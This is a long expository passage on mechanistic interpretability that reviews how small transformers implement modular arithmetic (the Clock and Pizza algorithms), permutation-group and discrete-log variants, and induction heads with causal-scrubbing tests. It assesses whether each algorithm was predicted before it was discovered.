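The researchers repeated the main tests on four more networks, identical except for their random starting weights. All four used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies varied between networks. When the researchers removed those frequencies, the networks did worse than chance.

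The account is less complete for individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, a simple combination of waves at one frequency explained at least 85% of the variation in the activation, and replacing all 433 with such combinations raised the loss by only 3%. The other 79 fit less well. Nanda and Lieberum describe a group of neurons that are active for every input and therefore never apply their threshold, and they weren't sure what use this was to the network.

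### How a network without a multiplication step multiplies

The trigonometric identities require multiplying one activation by another, which an ordinary layer cannot do directly. The network turned out to perform this multiplication in two places.

Attention is one place where the network multiplies waves. A head gives each token a weight and multiplies the information from that token by it. In this network, the weight on $x$ is close to one half plus a wave in $x$ minus the same wave in $y$. The information also consists of waves, so the result contains products of waves. Two of the four heads work this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The weights of the other two almost exactly complement each other, so together they just pass on the embeddings and make them larger. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and that these heads compensate for it.

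The other place is the MLP layer, where each neuron replaces negative sums with zero. Nanda and Lieberum give an approximation that shows how this can produce a product:

$$\max(0,\; 0.5 + \cos kx + \cos ky) \approx 0.71 + 0.695\cos kx + 0.695\cos ky + 0.43\cos kx\cos ky$$

The last term is the one the network needs, and the unwanted terms largely cancel when the output weights combine many neurons.

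The network can add with neuron functions of different shapes, though not every curved function works. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simpler network, without attention, to add modulo 23, and after training they replaced the neurons' function with others. The network still got every answer right with $x^2$ or $x^4$, but its accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance, with $x$ or $x^3$. Squaring shows most directly why some replacements work, because $(\cos A + \cos B)^2$ contains the term $2\cos A\cos B$.

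In a footnote to their first account, Nanda and Lieberum say that attention is the obvious way to multiply and that the use of the MLP neurons is "very surprising". The footnote is one of the few signs of what they had expected, and they wrote it after seeing the answer.

### What the algorithm revealed about grokking

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could track its development during training with two measures. The first, the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the logits, falls as the algorithm forms. The second, the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, rises as the network comes to depend on them.

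For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. From then to about pass 9,400, its accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed, but both measures showed the Fourier algorithm steadily forming. Accuracy jumped only during the next phase, up to about pass 14,000, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers.

The network made steady progress over thousands of passes, which a random walk wouldn't do. This contradicts an idea about grokking that Beren Millidge published in January 2022, that a network might wander at random among weights that fit the training data until it happened upon a general solution. He was guessing about how training reaches an algorithm and made no claim about which one, so his idea doesn't belong in a count of predicted algorithms. But it's the clearest case in this project of a stated expectation that turned out wrong.

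The algorithm also doesn't depend on grokking. When the researchers trained the network on enough of the pairs, its performance on training and test pairs improved together, without a long period of memorising without generalising.

### Whether anybody expected the algorithm

In the first account, Nanda says he neither predicted nor understood the algorithm beforehand, did nothing to encourage it, and found it only by working backwards from the weights. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, remarked that the algorithm makes a lot of sense once you see it, Nanda agreed but added that it was "emphatically not obvious in foresight".

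About nine months after the first account appeared, the mathematician Spencer Becker-Kahn argued that the algorithm is more natural than people had appreciated. The argument begins with the one-hot input. Write $1_x$ for the list with a single 1 at position $x$. Mathematicians combine two such lists by convolution, which adds up products of their entries:

$$(1_x * 1_y)(t) = \sum_s 1_x(t-s)\,1_y(s)$$

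where positions wrap around at 113. A term in this sum is nonzero only if $s = y$ and $t - s = x$, so the result has a single 1, at position $x+y$. For a network with one-hot inputs, then, modular addition is convolution.

The Fourier transform is essentially the only change of coordinates that simplifies every convolution at once. In Fourier coordinates each frequency becomes a separate multiplication that doesn't involve the others (mathematicians say that the transform diagonalises convolution). Carrying out those multiplications and transforming back gives, for a clock with $p$ hours where $p$ is odd,

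$$1_{x+y}(z) = \frac{1}{p}\left(1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2}\cos(w_k(x+y-z))\right)$$

The sum is the network's formula for its logits with every frequency included at equal weight. In the example modulo 7, the correct answer's total of 3 becomes $(1+6)/7 = 1$, and each other answer's total of −0.5 becomes $(1-1)/7 = 0$.

A commenter replied that they would have been far more impressed if somebody had used this reasoning to predict a network's algorithm in advance. They told a story about a professor who calls a step in a proof trivial, leaves for ten minutes to check, and returns to say that it is indeed trivial. Becker-Kahn replied that the post had never called the algorithm obvious, and that people often use mathematics to explain existing results first and to make predictions later. The commenter accepted that finding the right way to look at a result is progress.

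That settles whether the argument was worth making, but the commenter is still right about the timing. The mathematics is much older than the network, so anyone could have made the argument before August 2022, but Becker-Kahn made it only after the answer was public.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a different objection. Ordinary addition on one-hot inputs is also a convolution, so if being a convolution were enough, a network that learned ordinary addition should use Fourier components too. Shah guessed that it would instead turn each number into a magnitude and add the magnitudes. Becker-Kahn found the distinction puzzling, since ordinary and modular addition give the same result for sums below the modulus. Shah replied that training only on sums that never wrap around seems to produce a different representation, but acknowledged that the evidence was thin, because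 the one paper cited used a design that more or less forced the network to use magnitudes. Researchers have since found Fourier features in language models that do ordinary addition, so the guess doesn't hold in general. Shah still identified a real gap in the convolution argument, which shows that Fourier components would work well but not that training will produce them rather than something else that works.

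It is also wrong about some details of this network. Taken literally, it implies that the transformers would use all 56 frequencies, but they used between three and five. It also doesn't predict that two attention heads will mainly amplify the embeddings. It is more accurate for simpler networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that networks with one MLP layer and no attention used all the frequencies, which is about half as many as there are numbers. It doesn't predict whether a network will use the Clock algorithm or Pizza, another method that some networks trained on the same task use with the same circle.

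Another commenter thought that the clock used to teach modular arithmetic in school would have been a fair prediction by itself. The network does, in effect, turn a clock hand by $x$ hours and then by $y$ hours. This prediction would have been right about the circle and adding angles, but the commenter had to set aside the network's use of several frequencies and how it reads off its answer.

Somebody apparently derived the algorithm on their own, which is the best evidence that it could have been predicted. Shah reported that one person came up with it independently after being asked how they would solve the problem if they were a transformer. Nanda told AXRP about a DeepMind researcher who had also done so, and a footnote in the first account mentions a friend who did so while exploring grokking. These may well all be the same person.

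A derivation like that would be much better evidence of predictability than the convolution argument, since it seems to have started from the question rather than the answer. But nobody has published it, and none of the three mentions gives a date, so we can't check whether it came before Nanda's result or how much of the algorithm it covered. We also don't know how many other people tried. If twenty researchers had tried and only one had found the right algorithm, we would have heard only about the one who succeeded.

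Researchers still don't treat the result as following easily from the task. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) asks, as a central question, why a network given only the correct answers should rediscover the circle. He et al. partly explain this for their simpler network. They prove that frequencies compete within each neuron early in training, and that the random starting weights determine which one dominates. On that account, a researcher could predict from the task that the network would use waves, but would need the starting weights to predict which ones.

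### Scoring the case

| Level | What the network does | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representation | Places numbers on a few circles, as cosines and sines | Unanticipated; natural candidate from earlier networks |
| Procedure | Adds angles, compares the result with every answer, sums over frequencies | Unanticipated; natural candidate from mathematics |
| Wiring | Multiplies partly in two attention heads and partly in the MLP neurons | Unanticipated; no natural candidate |

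Of the findings, the circular representation came closest to having been predicted, because two papers had reported circles in similar networks before Nanda and Lieberum analyzed theirs. But those papers described what their own networks had learned, and there is no record of either predicting what a later network would learn.

For the procedure, the natural candidate is clock arithmetic combined with the convolution theorem. This explains the order of the steps but not the small number of frequencies, so a stricter reader could call it only a partial candidate. The wiring has no candidate, because the role for attention that Nanda and Lieberum found obvious accounts for only part of the multiplication. If the unnamed researcher's derivation were found to predate August 2022, the first two rows would probably become matches.

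## Re-analysis of arithmetic networks that seemed solved

When Nanda and Lieberum analyzed their network in 2022, they had no published algorithm to compare it with. Researchers who have studied arithmetic networks since then have had at least one, the Clock, so they can check how well a description of one network predicts what they find in the next.

If a paper concludes that networks trained in a certain way learn a certain algorithm, that conclusion is a recorded prediction about later networks with the same design and task. If the design or task differs, the earlier algorithm is only a natural candidate, unless someone said it would carry over.

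### Pizza, another way to add on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, like Nanda and Lieberum's network. Another had attention fixed at the same weight for every token, which rules out multiplication in the attention heads. Both networks learned to place the numbers on circles.

With fixed attention, the network simply adds the two points, which amounts to averaging them. If each step around the circle is an angle $w$, school trigonometry gives the average of the points for $a$ and $b$:

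$$\frac{1}{2}\big(\cos wa+\cos wb,\; \sin wa+\sin wb\big)=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The bracketed pair on the right is a point on the circle at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front is the average's distance from the centre, with a minus sign for some input pairs.

The network still has to double the angle and remove the minus sign, and absolute values do both. Write $m$ for the factor and $t$ for the half-angle $w(a+b)/2$. Since $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ follows $\cos 2t$ fairly closely,

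$$|m\cos t|-|m\sin t|\;\approx\;|m|\cos 2t\;=\;|m|\cos(w(a+b))$$

The same step with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the sine. Ordinary neurons can produce absolute values, because $|x|=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. Comparing the result with each possible answer $c$, as in the Clock, gives

$$\text{logit}(c)\approx\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The Clock's formula has only the second factor. The first factor is 1 when the two numbers are equal and shrinks as they move to opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre of the circle, so the average can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the factor still drops to about 0.03 for the worst pairs. Different frequencies have different worst pairs, so combining circles raised the network's accuracy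 from 32.8% of sums with one circle to 91.4% with three.

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. The first compares how the logits respond to small changes in the vector for $a$ and in the vector for $b$. The Pizza algorithm adds the vectors first, so the two responses should be the same, while in the Clock algorithm they generally differ. Their average similarity was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the ordinary one. The second measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, relative to its variation over all pairs. A low value points to Pizza, and the value was 0.17 in the network with fixed attention and 0.85 in the ordinary one. When the researchers isolated one circle in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula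 75%.

The researchers then trained many networks with attention somewhere between fixed and ordinary. Networks with weak attention tended to learn the Pizza algorithm and those with strong attention the Clock, though wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task had circular embeddings, and among networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The threshold for counting as circular was strict, since the main components of the embeddings had to be at least 99.5% pure waves. But some of the other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which they left for later study.

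### How the Pizza network doubles the angle

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, studied 151 networks with fixed attention to find out how their MLP neurons double the angle. A real network uses many neurons for each frequency. In the main network they examined, each neuron responds most strongly at its own phase $\phi$, and its output weights have a phase of almost exactly $2\phi$. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

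$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\max\Big(0,\cos\Big(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\Big)\Big)\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\frac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. In the main network, the rectangles' total area differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%.

Yip and colleagues also found that the Clock formula fitted the network's complete logits better than the Pizza formula ($R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86). Most neurons carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to $-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$. This term raises the correct answer's logit most when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, which is where Pizza is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles that could compensate for this weakness, but thought they hardly affected the final predictions. A researcher who fitted formulas only to the logits would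 have concluded this Pizza network was a Clock.

### Two accounts of networks that combine shuffles

The 120 ways to shuffle five objects form a group called $S_5$, in which doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as a single shuffle. Addition modulo 113 is also a group, but in $S_5$ the order of the two shuffles matters.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalised the Clock to any finite group. A group representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element $a$ of a group so that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining elements. Each finite group has a short list of basic representations. In the proposed algorithm, the network turns $a$ and $b$ into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer $c$ by the sum of the diagonal entries of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}$. That sum is largest when the product is the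 identity matrix, which it is if $c$ is the correct answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the algorithm reduces to the Clock.

According to the acknowledgments, Sam Marks came up with the core idea of the algorithm, and the project started with a conversation at a party. The idea may therefore have come before the analysis, but no dated statement of it exists.

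In their main $S_5$ network, two basic representations accounted for nearly everything in the embeddings and about 85% of the variance in the logits. One was the "standard" representation, which uses 4-by-4 matrices, and the other records only whether a shuffle is even or odd. When the researchers removed the standard matrix of the product from the neurons' activations, the loss rose from $2.4\times10^{-6}$ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. But that matrix explained only 11% of the variation in the relevant neurons, and most of the remaining variation depended on $a$ alone or $b$ alone.

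Chughtai and colleagues also expected that networks would tend to learn representations with small matrices, and that which of the two 4-by-4 representations they learned would be arbitrary. Instead, the networks often learned 5-by-5 representations as well, and they learned the standard representation clearly more often than the other 4-by-4 one. The paper reports this expectation together with the result, so it can't count as a recorded prediction.

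Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that a typical neuron's input took only a few distinct values, each shared by a set of shuffles. Each set is a coset, formed by combining every member of a smaller group inside $S_5$ with one fixed shuffle.

Suppose a neuron helps to detect whether two shuffles together move the object in place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle moves that object to some place $i$, and the second moves whatever is in some place $j$ to place 1. The neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on $j$, and the same numbers with the opposite sign depending on $i$. The two inputs cancel only if $i=j$, which means the object ends up in place 1. The neuron also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to cover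 those cases. Five objects give 25 pairs of start and end places, and the pairs that occur identify the combined shuffle.

For most neurons in 228 networks, the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total. Removing the neurons that didn't follow cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on $S_5$. If only whether the two inputs cancel matters, replacing each neuron's activation function with the absolute value should do no harm. This replacement cut the loss from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$. Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial even-or-odd case. They argued that cosets could also explain most of the earlier evidence, because the number of cosets that two shuffles share correlates with the sum of diagonal entries that Chughtai and colleagues had measured.

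Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both papers had described the individual neurons correctly. In every network they examined, the neurons followed a basic representation and were nearly constant on cosets. A neuron with both properties corresponds to a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. For the standard representation, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which the matrices rearrange in the same way as the five objects. The paper's list of contributions credits Jacob Drori with predicting that the vectors would form such a set, but doesn't give a date for the prediction.

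Neither earlier paper gave an exact account of how the neurons work together. To measure this gap, Wu and colleagues turned each explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. For all 100 networks trained on $S_5$, the coset explanation guaranteed a minimum accuracy of 0%. Their own explanation guaranteed close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest, many of which departed from it in identifiable ways. The 0% for cosets is weak evidence against that explanation, since a better proof based on it might have guaranteed a higher minimum.

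Their account also explains the preference that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The standard representation needs at least 5 vectors and therefore 25 neurons, while the other 4-by-4 representation needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used the group's multiplication table to predict where a network's embeddings would end up. For $S_5$, they predicted a 16-dimensional subspace of a 120-dimensional space, with two candidates tied. In ordinary training, the embeddings moved towards the predicted subspace long before test accuracy rose. When the researchers confined the embeddings to it from the start, the median time to grok fell from 64,050 steps to 150. They had also registered five possible formulas for how a partial head start would shorten the delay, and the one they expected to fit best did so.

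This counts as a match for representation. The prediction was much safer than it would have been in 2022, because earlier papers had already shown that such networks use basic representations. However, the formula that gives the subspace has nothing to adjust except the tie.

### Multiplication as addition in a different order

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) tested whether the Fourier account of addition extends to other operations modulo 97. They hypothesised that each operation would have its own Fourier pattern. They expected subtraction to resemble addition, and its embeddings did, but the weights leading to the logits did not. Multiplication looked very different, using all frequencies about equally. The researchers didn't try to write down an algorithm for it.

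Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, showed that the pattern depends on the order in which one lists the numbers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through every number except zero:

| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The discrete logarithm of a number modulo 7 is the power to which 3 must be raised to give that number. Multiplying 5 by 4 corresponds to adding their logarithms, 5 and 4, which makes 9, or 3 on a clock with six hours. The third power of 3 is 27, which leaves a remainder of 6 after division by 7, as does 20. Multiplication modulo a prime is therefore addition on a clock with one hour fewer than the prime, if the numbers are ordered by their logarithms.

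Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113, using the settings that Nanda and colleagues had used for addition. With the numbers in their usual order, the embeddings contained all frequencies. In logarithmic order, four frequencies stood out, and concentration rose from 0.07 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (fully concentrated). In that order, 496 of the 512 neurons each followed a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order. Nguyen found the same pattern for ten primes and, modulo 113, in about 80% of training runs. The evidence comes from the structure of the weights and activations, without ablations to confirm that the network depends on those four frequencies.

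Furuta and colleagues had already found that when they froze the middle of a network that had learned addition and trained new embeddings and output weights around it, the network learned multiplication faster. The reverse also worked, but reusing the embeddings didn't help. A Clock in logarithmic order would behave this way, because only the tables that turn numbers into angles and back would need to change. The researchers suggested that the algorithm might be transferable.

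An even simpler reason to expect the Clock was that multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 113 is, for the network, the same task as adding modulo 112 with the tokens renamed, because one-hot inputs carry no information about order. Chughtai and colleagues had also proposed their algorithm for every finite group, including this one, although it wasn't among the seven they tested. The Clock was therefore a strong candidate, and a generous reader could call it a recorded prediction.

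### Attempts to fit the addition networks into one account

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* starts from the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder limits the number to a coset, and the two cosets share only one number.

The researchers first thought that a network would use exact cosets when its modulus has suitable factors. Early results supported this, but the networks often learned only one frequency that matched a factor, along with others that didn't, and the neurons behaved much the same either way. The researchers therefore replaced cosets with approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. A neuron that follows a wave is active over one stretch of its circle. The network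 combines several circles to identify the answer, as in the Clock algorithm.

This revised account predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, the paper's formula shows that four random frequencies are enough to give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer's score exceeds every wrong answer's by at least a tenth of the correct answer's score. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five. In new networks with many different moduli, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically.

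Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, arguing that Clock and Pizza are the same mechanism. They report that the first-layer neurons in both kinds of network add a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$, as in Pizza. The products of waves that characterise the Clock appear in later layers and in the logits.

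Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for what separately trained networks have in common without assuming that they use waves. The method finds the directions in a network's activations that both vary a lot and affect the output. These directions form an algorithmic core if the network works with them alone and fails without them. Three transformers trained on the same simple random process had cores that pointed in almost unrelated directions but contained nearly the same information.

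For three networks that add modulo 53, Schiffman fitted a linear rule for how the core changes when the sum goes up by 1. At the moment of grokking, the rule became a set of rotations. Any linear rule that fits exactly has to consist of rotations, because 53 steps lead back to the start, so it is more informative that a linear rule fits so small a core. The networks differed in which rotations they used.

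With continued weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the networks came close to using all 26 possible frequencies. According to Schiffman, once the errors have almost vanished, the solution with the lowest weight penalty spreads the computation over every frequency. Logarithmic growth may therefore hold only when training stops early enough. The convolution argument wrongly implied that Nanda and Lieberum's network would use every frequency, but it fits these longer-trained networks better.

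### One algorithm or one coarser description

These accounts all describe networks that represent numbers as waves and pick the answer where the waves line up. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* compares this to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network of points. Breadth-first search is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the points in a queue or a linked list. By that standard, Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm.

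But that description leaves out the difference that Zhong and colleagues measured. With one circle isolated, the Pizza network failed on pairs a certain distance apart, and the ordinary network didn't. Predicting which sums will go wrong requires the more detailed description. The evidence therefore supports a shared, coarser description better than a single procedure. Extending that description to shuffles is harder to justify, because the paper relies there on the coset account, which Wu and colleagues found incomplete.

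The table compares each earlier description with later networks. It leaves out wiring, which these studies mostly didn't compare.

| Earlier description | Later networks | Representation | Procedure | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clock | Addition, ordinary attention | Held | Held | Matched |
| Clock | Addition, fixed attention | Held | Failed | Unanticipated; natural candidate for representation only |
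| Matrix multiplication | Shuffles | Held | Incomplete | Partly matched |
| Cosets | Shuffles | Held | Incomplete | Partly matched |
| All frequencies | Multiplication | Held in the usual order only | No claim | Partly matched |
| Clock | Multiplication | Held after reordering | Held after reordering | Unanticipated; natural candidate |
| Computed subspace | Shuffles | Held | No claim | Matched |

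The representation carried over at least partly in every case, although the table omits the non-circular networks that Zhong and colleagues left unexplained. The procedure carried over fully in two of the five cases. Of the five recorded predictions, two matched the results and three partly matched them.

On the coarser description, the two incomplete accounts of shuffles would also count as matches, raising the figure to four out of five, and Pizza would become a match for a natural candidate. However, researchers arrived at the coarser description only after seeing most of these networks, so the higher figure mainly reflects how well that description summarises known results. The stricter labels are the better guide to what anyone had predicted.

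## Induction heads, from discovery to tests of the stated algorithm

Each arithmetic network had one task, which mathematicians know several ways to do. A language model instead learns from ordinary text, where any regularity might help it predict the next word. One of the first algorithms researchers worked out in such models is a form of copying. If "Smith" followed "Doctor" earlier on a page, "Smith" is a good guess when "Doctor" appears again.

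In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described how small transformers use pairs of attention heads to continue repeated sequences. They called the later head in each pair an induction head.

### How two heads copy a sequence

Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (2022) explains the mechanism with a made-up name. A shortened version of its example is "Doctor Gigamuru left because Doctor", with each word treated as one token. A model with a single attention layer can learn that "Smith" is a common name and copy it to a position after "Doctor". It can't do this for "Gigamuru", which wasn't in its training data.

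A two-layer model can do this with two attention heads. At each position, a previous-token head in the first layer attends mostly to the token just before it and copies information about that token into the current position. The induction head in the second layer uses this information at the final "Doctor" to attend to an earlier position whose previous token was "Doctor".

| Position | Token | Previous token | Match with "Doctor" |
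| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Doctor | none | No |
| 2 | Gigamuru | Doctor | Yes |
| 3 | left | Gigamuru | No |
| 4 | because | left | No |
| 5 | Doctor | because | No |

The induction head therefore attends to position 2 and raises the logit of "Gigamuru". If nothing matches, it attends to a special token at the start of the text and contributes almost nothing.

A head searches by comparing queries with keys. It computes a query from the vector at the current position $i$ and a key from the vector at each position $j$ up to that point, and it gives the most weight to the positions with the highest scores:

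$$\text{score}(i,j) = (W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K h_j)$$

In the first layer, $h_j$ contains only the token at position $j$, so the score can't depend on the token before it. By the second layer, the previous-token head has added its output:

$$h_j = e(t_j) + P\,e(t_{j-1}) + \dots$$

Here $e(t_j)$ is the vector for token $t_j$, and the matrix $P$ describes what the previous-token head copies. The induction head's key weights $W_K$ pick out the second term, which gives

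$$\text{score}(i,j) \approx (W_Q\,e(t_i))\cdot(W_K P\,e(t_{j-1}))$$

Training sets these matrices so that the score is high when $t_{j-1}$ is the same token as $t_i$. One head's output enters another head's keys, which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition.

A model can also get the same result another way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of this in GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that adds each token's position to its vector. In the example, an earlier head at the final "Doctor" would attend to the first "Doctor" and copy its position, 1. The induction head would then shift that position forward by one and attend to position 2. With this method, the earlier head's output enters the queries instead of the keys, and no position has to store its previous token. Anthropic's models couldn't use this method because they kept positions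 out of the token vectors.

### How the researchers came upon the mechanism

Elhage and colleagues wanted to find simple algorithmic patterns in small transformers, and they don't mention having induction heads in mind. They studied models with no MLP layers and at most two layers of attention. In a two-layer model, they measured how strongly each second-layer head used the output of each first-layer head, and only one first-layer head stood out. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the second-layer heads connected to it often attended to earlier copies of the token that was about to come next.

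The paper presents the work in that order, which may not be the order in which it happened. Its list of contributions credits Chris Olah with discovering induction heads but doesn't explain how. Nanda told AXRP that he joined Anthropic after the discovery and couldn't speak to its history. He guessed that the pattern was easy to notice. When a passage repeats, every token in the second copy attends the same distance back, which makes a diagonal stripe on a plot of the head's attention. The behaviour is also very useful to a model. If it recognises a repeated 30-token string after five tokens, it can predict the other 25 with almost no difficulty.

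The researchers tested their hypothesis on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary knowledge of language is no help, and the heads still attended where the hypothesis predicted. The weights also fitted the account. A matrix that copies tokens should generally raise the logits of the tokens that go into it, which tends to give it positive eigenvalues. A matrix that matches tokens also tends to have positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matrices. The researchers considered whether this check was circular, because they had picked these heads for their strong composition, but strong composition doesn't have to be positive.

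No source shows that anyone predicted this circuit. But text compressors that use "prediction by partial matching" have followed a similar procedure since the 1980s, predicting the next character from what followed earlier copies of the last few characters. Researchers also already knew that many transformers have previous-token heads.

### The abrupt change during training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They studied in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. They measured it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th.

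The in-context learning score rose from below 0.15 to about 0.4 in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed flat. A score of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed no such rise.

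This surprised the researchers, because one might expect in-context learning to improve gradually and to be better in larger models. Instead, a two-layer model ended up with about the same score as a 13-billion-parameter model. The large model was better at every position, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. Nanda told AXRP that he would not have predicted this and that it still confused him.

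A common explanation for why induction heads form abruptly is that neither head in the pair is much use without the other. Nanda also suggested that most circuits may form suddenly, and that researchers noticed induction heads because their effect was large enough to cause a visible bump in the overall loss. These surprises were about training and performance, so they are not evidence for or against a prediction of the algorithm.

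### The evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers, and they gave six lines of evidence. They meant a looser kind of induction than exact copying, in which a head finds something earlier in the text that is similar to the current token and predicts something similar to what came next there.

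| Evidence | Type | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Correlation | All sizes |
| A design that makes induction easier also changes when in-context learning appears | Intervention on the design | One and two layers |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Ablation | Up to six layers |
| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Examples | 13 billion parameters |
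| Weights reveal how induction heads work | Reverse engineering | Small, without MLP layers |
| Large models resemble small ones on these measures | Analogy | Large |

The ablations are the strongest evidence. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. The researchers considered the ablations only suggestive for small models with MLP layers, and they ran none on their full-scale models, which would have required much more compute.

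The change of design tests the mechanism more directly. The researchers let each head mix the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns $\sigma(\alpha)$, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. A single head can then match the current token with the token just before another position, without help from an earlier layer. If induction drives in-context learning, one-layer models with this design should acquire it, and two-layer models should acquire it sooner. The experiment confirmed both predictions. Nanda pointed out on AXRP that this experiment doesn't depend on how researchers identify induction heads, but that it also doesn't prove that large models use the same circuit.

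For the largest model, the evidence that induction heads can do more than copy comes from a few striking examples. One head attended to the right words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another worked on invented lines such as "January bird" and "grey bird", each followed by a number that depended on the types of words in the line. At "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish", which is also a month and an animal, rather than to "grey bird". On similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. Both heads also copied random sequences, so they met the strict definition of an induction head.

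The researchers themselves cautioned that large models have many more heads, and that other kinds of composition could form in the same window and account for much of the in-context learning. The steady score after the window also doesn't guarantee that the same heads remain responsible for it. In Quanta Magazine, Jacob Hilton of OpenAI said only that induction heads "seem to be involved".

### Redwood's test of the simple algorithm

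Two outside researchers published replications alongside the work by Olsson and colleagues. Tom Lieberum found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and in GPT-Neo, a family of openly available models. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found them in two-layer models and replaced their attention with idealised rules. A rule that attended only to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the previous-token head. For an induction head, a rule that matched single tokens exactly recovered only about 65%, and allowing matches of two tokens added 10 percentage points.

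Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* then introduced a stricter test, based on the idea that an explanation of a network implies which activations can be replaced without changing the network's behaviour. Ordinary activation patching typically replaces a component to find out whether it matters. In causal scrubbing, the researcher uses activations from other inputs to replace everything that the explanation treats as irrelevant, then checks whether the network still works.

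Suppose researchers think the induction head's query depends only on the final "Doctor" in "Doctor Gigamuru left because Doctor". To test this, they keep that token's direct contribution to the query but replace the first-layer heads' contributions with those from an unrelated text. If the explanation is right, the model should still predict "Gigamuru".

For *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022), Redwood's researchers applied this method to a two-layer model without MLP layers. They tested it on tokens after which induction tends to help. The model's average loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received an unrelated text. They scored each explanation by how much of that difference it recovered, where $L$ is the loss after scrubbing:

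$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{0.213-L}{0.213-0.160}$$

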